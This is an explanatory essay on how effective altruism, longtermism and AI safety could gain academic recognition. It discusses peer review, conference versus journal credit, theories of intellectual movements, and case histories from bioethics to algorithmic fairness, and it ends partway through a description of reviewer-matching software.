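# Academic infrastructure for effective altruism and AI safety: societies, conferences, reviewers and citations

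## What makes a subject an academic field?

Academic infrastructure consists of the institutions and people that researchers rely on to publish, judge and reward each other's work. It includes journals, conferences, learned societies, and the reviewers whom editors and funders trust. Philosophy and chemistry have had all of this for generations, but effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety have not. Much of their early literature appeared on web forums and in reports from institutes funded by private donors, and universities gave its authors little credit for it.

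### The subjects and how they overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its closest academic counterpart is global priorities research, in which mainly philosophers and economists study how to do the most good with limited resources. A philosopher might ask how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and an economist how to compare spending on malaria with spending on preventing the next pandemic.

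Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument has three premises: future people matter as much as present ones, there could be a vast number of them, and actions today can affect how their lives go. Some philosophers defend the stronger view that this is *the* key priority. Critics reply that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, or that the argument relies too heavily on small probabilities of huge outcomes.

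Existential risk studies is interdisciplinary research on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. One part of it is alignment, which means getting systems to pursue intended goals.

None of these subjects contains all the others. Longtermists have a reason to study existential risk, since extinction would end humanity's whole future, but so does someone who cares only about people alive today. Advanced AI appears on most lists of existential risks, so some AI safety research falls under existential risk studies, but work on stopping a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice does not. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or farm animal welfare and have no particular interest in the far future. An AI safety researcher may reject effective altruism.

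The subjects also differ in how easily they fit into existing university departments. An experiment on a language model looks like computer science, and an argument about duties to future people looks like moral philosophy, but a study of how a pandemic, a food shortage and a war might make one another worse has no obvious department.

### How one paper earns credit

Under a post about why knowledgeable people so rarely write on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, an academic commented that a 9,000-word forum post cannot go on an academic CV and counts for "absolutely nothing in an academic career", while the same text in a peer-reviewed journal counts for a lot. Writing forum posts also takes time away from the papers, books and grant applications that universities look at when they decide on promotion and tenure (a permanent job, usually after several years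 on probation).

Suppose the author sends those 9,000 words to a philosophy journal instead. An editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it at once. Otherwise, the editor looks for reviewers, often through the works the manuscript cites. They are normally two or more specialists who hold a doctorate and have published on the subject. The reviewers stay anonymous to the author. At many journals the author is also anonymous to the reviewers, and at some to the editor as well. The reviewers recommend that the editor accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. Requests for changes are common, and a paper may go through several rounds over months or years.

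Forum readers also give feedback, which is sometimes very good. But it mostly comes after publication, from whoever happens to be interested, and commenters can't hold a text back until the author fixes it.

If the editor accepts the paper, it becomes an archival publication, a reviewed and permanent version of record that the author cannot publish again elsewhere. The ban on publishing twice matters for careers because it lets a committee treat each entry on a CV as a separate piece of work. Other scholars can cite either the forum post or the article, but Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that universities use to count citations, cover journals, books and conference proceedings rather than forums.

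Hiring and promotion committees next judge the paper, and their members may never read it. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, written for the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies. Evaluators presume that a paper in a venue with high standards is significant. Amato and colleagues consider this shortcut useful but not definitive, since a paper can be weaker or stronger than its venue suggests. They want committees to judge the quality of ideas, not the length of a publication list. They also concede that the number of papers has grown so much that some peers cannot evaluate a candidate's work in full, which pushes evaluators back towards counting papers.

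Letters from outside experts offer more direct evidence. CRA's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* (1999) said such letters should establish that the candidate's intellectual contribution led to the benefits claimed for it, and how large and significant its impact was. A young subject has few senior professors who can write them. Some universities made the shortage worse by refusing letters from anyone without an academic affiliation. CRA objected to that rule because some of the best computer scientists worked in industrial laboratories. AI safety has the same difficulty, since much of its expertise is in companies and independent institutes.

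Grant panels also use the publication record. An applicant cites earlier literature to show that the problem is real and unsolved, and lists past papers to show that the team can do the work. An applicant whose best writing is on a forum has less evidence for both claims, however good the writing is.

### Why some conferences count like journals

In philosophy and economics, a conference is mainly a place to try out a draft. Philosophers get their credit from journal articles and books. Economists circulate working papers, sometimes for years, but hiring committees give the most weight to the eventual journal article. A talk at a good conference can be listed on a CV, but it does not replace the article.

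In machine learning, authors submit complete papers to leading conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, by a fixed deadline. Reviewers assess the papers, and the organisers publish the accepted ones in archival proceedings. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), a short memo for deans and other senior leaders, describes rigorously reviewed conferences as the primary publication venue in computing research. It ranks these conferences equal to or above journals and mentions acceptance rates below 20%.

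In 1999, the Computing Research Association (CRA) explained why computer scientists favored conferences over journals. A conference paper was published in about seven months, while a journal article took one to two years. It also received four or five reviews, compared with two or three for a journal paper, and its authors had to present the work to their peers. The CRA acknowledged that conferences imposed tight page limits and left authors little time to polish their papers.

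Those numbers come from a 1994 report, and the one about reviews is probably the most outdated. Amato and colleagues report that rising submissions have left conference organisers and journal editors struggling to find reviewers with the right expertise. Four or five reviews are less useful if the reviewers do not know the topic. Speed is still a good argument for conferences in a subject where a result can be out of date within a year. Philosophical arguments rarely become outdated that quickly, and economists can share results quickly through working papers, so neither discipline has had the same reason to shift academic credit to conferences.

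The kind of work also matters. Much of computing consists of building things, and anyone can build something new, so a researcher has to show that the new thing is *better*, for example because it is faster or can solve a wider class of problems. Part of the idea is in the program or chip itself, which colleagues can run themselves. Theorists, whose work looks more like mathematics, kept up a tradition of expanding their conference papers into journal articles, but experimenters had less need to.

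CRA wrote its 1999 memo because tenure committees still took "publish" to mean publishing in archival journals, which it argued handicapped computer scientists' careers. Departments then had to make the same argument to colleagues at their own universities. The computer science department at the University of Alaska Fairbanks quoted the memo in *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* when it proposed its own promotion criteria. Swarthmore College's computer scientists send the 2025 memo to the college's tenure committee with each candidate's file, according to *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*. Even in a discipline as large and rich as computing, people still find it worth explaining where their best work appears, a quarter of a century after the 1999 memo.

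Workshops differ from the main conferences, although many take place at them. A workshop is a small meeting on a narrow topic, usually lasting a day. Its organisers tend to accept short or unfinished papers after a light review, and most do not publish archival proceedings, so authors can collect comments and later submit the full paper to a main conference or a journal. A paper at a NeurIPS workshop is not a NeurIPS paper, and an experienced committee member will notice the difference on a CV.

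Preprints, which authors post online before review, have a similar standing. They spread ideas quickly, and Amato and colleagues note that a preprint can receive more citations and downloads than the reviewed version. They also warn that a person can build an impressive-looking record from unreviewed preprints and papers in dubious venues.

### Learned societies, fields and disciplines

A learned society is a membership body for researchers that typically runs conferences, publications and prizes. The American Philosophical Association and the American Economic Association are examples. Societies often advertise jobs too, and they speak for their members to universities and governments. CRA is not quite a learned society, because its members are organisations rather than individual scholars, but its memos are a good example of speaking for members in this way. A national body can present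 a request about conferences as the norm of a whole discipline, whereas a department making the same request for its own conferences sounds self-interested.

A subject doesn't need a society for some purposes. NeurIPS, for instance, is run by its own non-profit foundation. But people still have to review the papers and choose the programme, mostly unpaid, and they do this more willingly if it helps their careers. Amato and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to give service on a conference committee at least as much weight as journal editing gets in other subjects.

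A discipline is a subject with its own departments, degrees and permanent posts, such as philosophy or computer science. A field is a group of researchers who share problems, venues and a literature, inside one discipline or across several. Machine learning is a field within computer science. AI safety is a field that spans several disciplines, with most of its technical work in computer science and other parts in law, philosophy and public policy.

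No authority certifies a new field, so in practice a group of researchers forms one once they read and cite each other and know where to send a paper. But without a discipline of their own, they don't control jobs. A philosopher who works on longtermism needs a post in a philosophy department or somewhere similar, and the people who decide who gets it will mostly work on other topics and apply philosophy's standards.

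Even researchers in neighbouring areas can misread each other's publication records. Amato and colleagues point out that in some areas of computing a student publishes two or three papers in a whole doctorate, while in others a student may publish several in a year. Theorists list authors alphabetically, and other groups put the senior author last. In their memo, Amato and colleagues recommend that hiring and tenure documents spell out the standards of the candidate's own area. This is harder for somebody who works across philosophy, economics and biosecurity, because there may be no settled standard to spell out. A philosophy department may not know how to judge a machine learning conference paper, and a long article in an ethics journal may do little for a candidate in computer science.

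### Two routes to recognition

Researchers in a young field can publish inside existing disciplines, or they can build separate venues.

Publishing inside a discipline means sending a paper on the ethics of extinction to a philosophy journal, or one on deceptive language models to a machine learning conference. The author immediately benefits from the venue's reputation and gets reviewers from outside the movement, but the paper has to answer a question the discipline already recognises, in a form its reviewers accept. People disagree about how much forum writing could meet these requirements. One contributor to a forum discussion thought that only a very small minority of posts would fit straightforwardly into an existing scientific field. Others, who publish both on the forum and in academic venues, reply that writing for reviewers makes their thinking clearer, and that authors can still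 link to the finished article on the forum.

A new subject can also take this route partway. An established journal can devote a special issue to it, or a large conference can open a special track, a part of the programme with its own topic and reviewing criteria. The field then gets some say over what counts as good work, and the work appears under the journal's or conference's name.

Separate venues give the field more control. The academic who complained about the 9,000-word post wanted online journals with titles such as *Longtermism* or *Existential Risk Review*, whose editors would watch the forum for promising posts and invite their authors to turn them into articles. A contributor to another forum discussion, *Creating more EA aligned journals or conferences*, proposed a looser system in which one administrator would check drafts for basic quality and accept most of them. A draft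 would be labelled "peer reviewed" once perhaps three members of an expert board had commented on it in public. More recently, *An Alignment Journal* presented the founders' plans for a philanthropically funded journal for alignment research.

The commenter was optimistic about how universities would receive such journals, and thought most academics accept as legitimate anything that looks like a journal and has genuine peer review. That may be enough to get an article onto a CV, but the article is less likely to count for much, because evaluators rely on a journal's record and a new journal has none. They also have reason to be suspicious, since Amato and colleagues report a notable increase in predatory journals and "ghost" conferences. A small field also has trouble finding referees. If the only people qualified to review for its journal are its contributors' colleagues and grantees, an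 outside committee may reasonably doubt how independent the reviews are.

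## How did earlier fields win recognition?

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, began in the 1960s among a few theologians and philosophers. By 1984 most American medical schools required a course in it. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, began in the same decade and has never become part of mainstream medicine. Both had committed founders and private donors, and both irritated experts in neighbouring fields. Sociologists have a theory of why some new subjects win over established scholars, and the histories of individual fields offer a rough test of it.

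### A theory of intellectual movements

In *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross asked under what social conditions a new scholarly movement appears, gains followers and prestige, and becomes stable. They defined scientific/intellectual movements (SIMs) as "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" against resistance from other scholars. Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller (2025) adopted this definition in *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*.

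A SIM must meet resistance, so a large research programme that nobody objects to is not one. It must also be organised, with core members who knowingly share a programme, which rules out one professor with an unpopular idea. Frickel and Gross call SIMs inherently political, because any plan to change what a field studies would change who gets its jobs, money and attention. SIMs are temporary, and end when they disappear or settle into a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline. Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit-fly genetics became established in this way, while psychologism, the view that logic rests on psychology, failed in early twentieth-century German philosophy.

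The theory itself consists of four propositions:

1. A SIM is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars object to the main tendencies of their field. A grievance makes people ready to join. Newcomers can have the same effect: women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s found that its accepted wisdom did not fit their own experience.
2. A SIM is more likely to succeed if it has access to key resources, such as grants, jobs, prestige, and rare equipment or data.
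3. It does better the more places it has where members can spend time with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments.
4. Its success also depends on framing, that is, on whether members describe their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field. They may, for instance, present themselves as the heirs of thinkers whom their colleagues admire.

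The proposition about grievances concerns how movements begin, and the others concern how they succeed. A conference can help with all of the others because it brings in recruits, adds prestige and lets members practise explaining the movement to outsiders.

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, interviewed Frickel about the theory (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Muehlhauser introduced the propositions as a starting point that fitted the cases known so far, with no comprehensive study of SIMs behind them. Asked who might use the theory in practice, Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field, but described the "product" as still under development. He did defend its central assumption. He thinks the common belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. In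 his view, new ideas are necessary, but the ones that win have supporters who build networks and alliances.

Frickel also thought that case studies, which make up most of the research on SIMs, reveal little about the wider conditions that produce these movements. He wanted comparisons between disciplines and countries, and he wondered whether SIMs come in waves, as political protests do. Social psychology and criminology both emerged around the 1930s, and universities started degree programmes in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies in the 1970s. If SIMs do come in waves, the founders' skill matters less than the history of any one field suggests, because some founders started at a good time. Frickel had not yet worked out how to collect the data to test this.

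The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, objects to the word "general". He thinks Frickel and Gross offer generalisations about conditions that help or hinder a movement, with few details of how particular institutions and networks produced change. The proposition about resources has a further weakness, because a movement that is already winning attracts money and jobs. To test the proposition, one has to know whether successful movements were well funded before they began to succeed.

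### When the money comes from the wrong place

Veigl and colleagues used the theory to study an ongoing dispute in biology. Supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis argue that standard evolutionary theory focuses too much on genes, and that organisms also steer their own evolution, for example by altering their surroundings. The movement seemed to have most of what Frickel and Gross recommend. All 14 researchers whom Veigl and colleagues formally interviewed were tenured professors. The movement had a founding meeting in Austria in 2008, an edited book in 2010, a debate in *Nature* in 2014 and a joint meeting of the Royal Society and the British Academy in 2016. Around that time, some leading members also won a $7.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation.

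The grant paid for coordinated research and made the movement much more visible, but it also made the movement easier to attack. Templeton supports work on the relationship between science and religion, and in the early 2000s it became known that the foundation had funded people who later promoted intelligent design, the claim that evolution needed a divine designer. The foundation has since distanced itself from intelligent design, but Jerry Coyne, a prominent evolutionary biologist, still accused "grant-hungry scientists with their hands out" of promoting Templeton's agenda. Such accusations let opponents dismiss a whole movement without addressing each of its arguments.

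The movement's leaders responded by criticising members who lost their temper at meetings or spoke disrespectfully to journalists, and by presenting their ideas as an extension of existing theory with a long pedigree. They still worried that the hostility would put off younger researchers, who had no tenure to protect them. Veigl and colleagues did most of their fieldwork in 2018 and 2019, and set out to understand the dissenters rather than to give both sides equal weight. They don't predict which side will win. But the case is a useful warning for any field that depends on a few donors, because the donors' reputations affect the field's own.

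### Friends on an island

Frickel and Gross's theory treats recruits, money and prestige as resources that a movement has in varying amounts. John Parker, a sociologist at the University of Oslo, is more interested in how a movement's members interact in person. In *Island Time*, Parker (2025) studies "theory groups", small groups of researchers who develop a new theory and work together to get other scientists to accept it. The book is based on fifteen years of observing one such group, the Resilience Alliance, whose members study how linked social and ecological systems cope with shocks. C. S. "Buzz" Holling, one of the most influential ecologists of the twentieth century, led the group.

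The group met on remote islands, and Holling ran the meetings using methods for creative group work he had worked out in earlier collaborations. Parker thinks that faith in the project, solidarity and fun helped members develop ideas that challenged the status quo in their fields. In the book's *Introduction*, he argues that network maps, the usual tool for studying such groups, cannot show how these meetings produce new ideas. Frickel had already singled out Parker's earlier work with Edward Hackett on emotions as quite new for the theory.

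Parker recounts in *Case Study and Methods* how the group became one of the main theory groups in sustainability science. According to the chapter *Collapse*, members then struggled to turn a close group of friends into a formal organisation without losing the habits and relationships that had made it work. They split over what to do next, and eventually decided to disband and reorganise. The leaders had asked Parker for advice based on his research, and his answers shaped their decisions, so the ending is harder to treat as a natural experiment. Still, the difficulty sounds familiar, since a learned society needs elections, budgets and open membership, and a group that runs on friendship may not want any of them.

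### Muehlhauser's case histories

Three years after the interview, Muehlhauser was working for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder that was deciding how to support research on risks from advanced AI. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) covers how earlier fields grew, especially where donors tried to make them grow. He concluded that people have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

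"Often" is hard to quantify here, because Muehlhauser picked cases that had good sources and looked similar to AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. He found candidates partly in collections of philanthropic success stories, which are unlikely to include donors who paid for workshops in a field that then vanished. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases much faster, budgeting under ten hours for the conservative legal movement. He warns that his impressions of the cases he studied quickly are even more likely to be mistaken.

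Some of his cases also owed much of their success to outside events. Friedrich Hayek and other free-market economists spent decades cultivating academics and journalists, but their breakthrough came in the 1970s, when high inflation and unemployment together discredited the dominant economic policies. Unlike most new fields, they also had rich backers whose businesses stood to gain from their proposals. The big American environmental organisations hardly helped to write the law that gave environmentalists one of their best legal tools, a requirement that federal agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects. Statistical work has not settled the matter either. According to *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022), the best ways to grow a new field remain unclear.

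### Bioethics and the authority that doctors gave up

For a long time American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics, and their approach was to do what was best for the patient and do it competently. This stopped being enough in the 1960s and early 1970s, when surgeons began to transplant hearts and the public learned of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Scientists at conferences in the early 1960s admitted that the new medicine worried them, which fits the proposition about complaints from high-status people. But most of the medical profession saw ethical analysis as a distraction from treating patients.

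Theologians and philosophers were more receptive to bioethics. In 1969 Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, with money from John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the federal National Endowment for the Humanities. They expected a staff of four or five at most, and were astonished at how fast the centre grew. It hired researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal.

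The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, in 1971. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its staff built up a research library and edited an encyclopedia and a bibliography of bioethics. Authors in a new field need earlier literature to cite, and these resources helped them find it. The foundation also funded a programme in medical ethics at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and another at the University of Wisconsin's medical school a year later.

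Bioethics also had an early membership body, the Society for Health and Human Values. It grew out of a church committee on medical ethics and started in 1970 with substantial money from the Russell Sage Foundation. Muehlhauser considers the society less influential than the two institutes. In 1998 it merged with two other societies to form today's American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, so the field won most of its standing before it had a unified national society.

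Staff at the Kennedy Institute wrote two of the field's most influential texts. The *Belmont Report* (1978), written mainly by Tom Beauchamp for a government commission, set out ethical principles for research on human subjects. Beauchamp and James Childress also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook built around four principles: respect for patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. When medical schools began to require ethics courses, doctors had not written a rival textbook because there had been no market for one, so students learned medical ethics in the bioethicists' vocabulary.

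Muehlhauser takes most of his figures on teaching from *Before Bioethics* (2013), by the historian and philosopher Robert Baker. An encyclopedia entry, *Bioethics Education*, adds a survey from 1974.

| Year | Medical schools | What they taught |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 94 that responded | None required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught none at all |
| 1974 | 107 that responded | 97 taught medical ethics, and 6 required it |
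| 1984 | Share of US schools | 84% required a course in the first two years |
| 2008 | 59 in the data | All required coursework in bioethics |

The surveys reached different schools and may have asked different questions, so small differences between their results mean little. But the rise in compulsory teaching is far too big to explain that way. Most schools already taught some medical ethics in 1974, often as an elective or within another course, and over the next ten years it became compulsory. This created the steady demand for teachers that a field needs to have permanent posts.

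Hospitals provided more demand for bioethics. A survey published in 1983 covered more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds and found that only 4.3% had an ethics committee. A presidential commission encouraged hospitals to create them and published a model law. Two years later the share had reached 60%, and in 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began requiring a committee or something equivalent. Most of the new committee members had never been asked to think about ethics as a job, and they could use the bioethicists' principles.

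Baker argues that bioethicists got this role instead of doctors because the doctors gave it up. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) left doctors to interpret its ethical principles for themselves, so it had little authority when judges, officials and legislators looked for guidance. Baker compares the effect to the American ban on alcohol, which created an opening for makers of soft drinks.

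He supports this with a comparison to Europe, where hospitals had the same new technologies but medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly reserved dialysis for younger patients. Bioethicists in Europe became second-tier authorities at best. The comparison counts strongly against the idea that new technology alone created the field. It is weaker evidence about the role of money, since European bioethicists may also have lacked backers like Rockefeller and Kennedy.

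American donors and agencies certainly mattered. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey think bioethics would very likely have been stillborn without them. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million, spread from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics, though he admits it's hard to know how the field would have fared without it. He also thinks the funders were lucky, because they did the obvious things and the commissions and court cases then arrived just as there were people ready to advise them.

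Doctors were annoyed when bioethicists took over medical ethics. Many thought medical expertise was necessary for judging medical ethics, and perhaps sufficient, and early bioethicists tended to be more cautious about new treatments than doctors were. People still disagree about whether the change was good for medicine, and a field can gain authority over a subject without having better answers.

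### Entering through law schools and licensing exams

Bioethicists filled a gap that doctors had left. The founders of law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, had to get into law schools already full of confident experts. For this second history, Muehlhauser relies on Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which he considers perhaps the most impressive of more than 50 book-length histories he read or skimmed.

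Law and economics started at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Much of its later growth came from one organiser, Henry Manne, who ran courses of several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and similar ones for judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. Manne also set up fellowships, named after the John M. Olin Foundation, that helped economics students to take a law degree. Of 33 fellows, 16 got academic jobs, mostly in law schools. The fellowships solved a problem that any interdisciplinary field has, by giving fellows a qualification that the people hiring them already respected.

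In the 1980s the Olin Foundation paid for law and economics programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had one, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and Penn, Stanford, Columbia and several more started Olin-funded programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989.

Having plenty of easy work to do helped. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that went from first idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days. He joked that he had won tenure by telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Even law professors who disliked the conclusions could see that the tools produced something. Teles also notes that professors and judges came to Manne's courses for the intellectual excitement, and that the valuable professional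 networks were a by-product.

Geriatrics, the medicine of old age, shows how much the cost of winning recognition depends on a field's starting position. By the early 1980s it already had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was small for a country with an ageing baby boom. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants in the field, worth $451 million, for training, research, new centres and curricula. Its grantees also persuaded licensing agencies to put questions about geriatrics into medical exams. Medical schools teach what their students will be tested on, so an exam question can get geriatrics taught when a good journal article can't.

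### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Two of Muehlhauser's cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew very slowly. Cryonics companies had frozen about 250 people by about 2015, half a century after the practice began. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines, called assemblers, that would build almost any object by placing atoms precisely. Eric Drexler made it famous in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers.

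The simplest explanation is that scientists found the central claims implausible. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. Muehlhauser accepts that this may be the full explanation. But he noticed that advocates in both fields had also antagonized the scientists whose help they most needed. They courted the press and the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists (who study living things at low temperatures) and chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money.

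The two groups of scientists then drew a line between real science and the newcomers, which sociologists call boundary work. The most detailed account of the cryonics case comes from Mike Darwin, a cryonicist with an obvious stake in it. He says cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for positions in professional societies, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. They also asked a California funeral regulator to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down.

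Darwin's claim about membership rules has support beyond his own account. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology amended its bylaws to let its governors, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel people who took part in or promoted freezing the dead in anticipation of reviving them. The rule did not forbid research on freezing organs or tissue, so a scientist with a private interest in cryonics could presumably stay a member by keeping quiet about it. Even so, the rule shows how a learned society can shut out a field, because anyone who argued for cryonics among cryobiologists risked losing access to the discipline's main society.

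Drexler published a paper on molecular engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book, and a long technical treatment in 1992. But by then the public pictured nanotechnology as self-copying machines that might cure all diseases or consume the planet. In 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange in which Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's assemblers could not work. Around the same time, President George W. Bush signed a law backing the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. The money went to chemistry and materials science, and Drexler was largely left out. The word "nanotechnology" won academic recognition without the research programme it originally described.

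A new field can win recognition without being polite. The bioethicists annoyed doctors but succeeded because courts, commissions and medical schools could give them authority without doctors' approval. Cryonicists and nanotechnologists had no such alternative. They made claims about what is physically possible, and they insulted the people best placed to check those claims, join their fields or recommend them to funders. It is unclear how much politeness would have helped. Muehlhauser is very uncertain that the hostility made any difference, and friendlier cryonicists would still have had no revived patients to show as evidence.

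### From a fairness workshop to an ACM conference

In computer science, research on algorithmic fairness won recognition more quickly. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a one-day workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop ran every year until 2018, at various host conferences and once alongside a meeting on data transparency. In February 2018 the community held its own conference in New York, with reviewed, archival proceedings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest learned society in computing, sponsored the conference from 2019, and it later took the name FAccT.

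Events outside the universities helped. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The software's makers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

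Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues then proved that the two sides could both be right. If one group reoffends more often than another and predictions are imperfect, a score that means the same thing in both groups can't also make each kind of error equally often in both. The groups will differ in the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags, the share of reoffenders it misses, or both. This result turned a political dispute into a question on which computer scientists could prove theorems.

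The first stand-alone conference also published *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Newspapers could explain that result in a sentence, and other researchers could cite a reviewed paper for it.

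Because computing departments already treated reviewed conferences like journals, a new conference with strict reviewing could start to help people's careers within a few years. Authors from law and the social sciences still needed journal articles, so the organisers offered them a non-archival option, publishing only an abstract of the reviewed paper.

Funding was awkward here too, because technology companies sponsored a conference where researchers criticised such companies. In 2021 the organisers suspended Google's sponsorship after the company had parted with both leaders of its ethical AI team, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The conference continued, and by then it had ACM's name and several years of proceedings.

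### Welfare biology

Animal advocates have been trying to win recognition for longer, with less success. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed "welfare biology" in the journal *Biology & Philosophy*. He defined it as the study of living things and their environments with respect to welfare, meaning enjoyment minus suffering. He wanted biologists to investigate which animals are conscious, whether their lives go well or badly, and how people could improve those lives. Their research would cover wild animals, many of which die of hunger, disease or predation soon after birth.

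Ng also proposed an evolutionary model and concluded from it that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff published a correction in the same journal, identifying a mistake in the original argument and withdrawing that conclusion. The correction took 24 years, which suggests that few people had been working closely on the problem, since in a busier field another researcher would probably have found the mistake and published it sooner.

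The framing is difficult. Conservation biologists mainly value species, populations and ecosystems, and many regard predation and disease as parts of a healthy system. They will think that someone who proposes to reduce the suffering of individual mice has misunderstood nature or might damage it. Animal welfare scientists care about individuals, but most study animals on farms, in laboratories and in zoos, where people control the conditions.

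Two non-profits have tried to avoid this problem. Animal Ethics, which promotes concern for all animals, published its own case studies of how new scientific fields form. Wild Animal Initiative, created in 2019 when two smaller groups merged, concentrates on academics. It calls the field "wild animal welfare science", which sounds like an extension of an existing science, and gives grants to researchers in ordinary university departments. A biologist who already tracks the survival of young birds can add a measure of stress or body condition without first agreeing that nature contains more suffering than joy.

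In Frickel and Gross's terms, the movement has some resources and has improved its framing, but it has few places to recruit and no large group of senior biologists with a grievance. It also has no court or government commission that urgently needs its advice, as bioethics had in the 1970s. Its grantees still work as ecologists or animal scientists and publish in those disciplines' journals.

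## How do citations decide who reviews papers and grant proposals?

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about whether the movement had become too insular, one commenter regretted that its members made so little effort to establish their ideas in universities. The commenter was writing a grant proposal and felt that half of its citations would be to blog posts, which seemed like a disadvantage. The commenter suggested that Forum authors treat their posts as preprints and also submit them to peer-reviewed open-access journals, and that the movement organise scientific conferences and form an academic society.

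Academic publishing would bring more readers from outside the movement and provide sources that look respectable in a bibliography. The commenter argued that it would also affect who reviews papers and proposals. Editors and funders often pick reviewers from the people cited in a paper or proposal, or found through a literature search. If most of the relevant literature is in blog posts, these methods miss the people who know it best. Another forum user replied that academics have different reasons for doing research, so publishing would be harder than the commenter thought.

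### How journal editors find reviewers

Suppose a philosophy journal receives a manuscript on the ethics of human extinction. The editor works on Kant and doesn't know the topic, so she looks for reviewers in the reference list, which contains ten journal articles and ten forum posts. She can find a journal author's department, email address and other publications in a few minutes. Forum writers may use pseudonyms, and those who use their real names may have no doctorate or university post. She could still read their posts and write to them, but with forty other manuscripts to handle, she will probably ask the journal authors, who are easier to check.

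A literature search can't find anyone who isn't in the database. Large publishers give editors reviewer-finding tools that search databases much like Scopus and Web of Science, which leave out forums. A researcher who writes for both journals and forums appears only for her academic work. Someone with three articles on personal identity and 50,000 words of forum posts on AI risk looks like a specialist in personal identity.

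Some journals let authors suggest reviewers, and authors tend to suggest people they know. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, studied neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which allowed such suggestions until 2014. Authors had nominated more than half of the reviewers who had once written a paper with one of them. A suggestion could help an unknown forum author get a first invitation to review, but the editor still has to decide that this person is qualified.

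### Matching software at machine learning conferences

A conference with thousands of submissions can't find reviewers this way. Laurent Charlin and Richard Zemel built the Toronto Paper Matching System to automate much of the matching, and leading machine learning conferences began to use it in the early 2010s. Reviewers upload some of their own papers, and the software scores each reviewer for each submission by comparing the words in the reviewer's papers with the words in the submission. The organisers then run a second program that looks for the assignments with the highest total score. It has to give each paper enough reviewers, keep each reviewer's load below a limit and avoid conflicts of interest.

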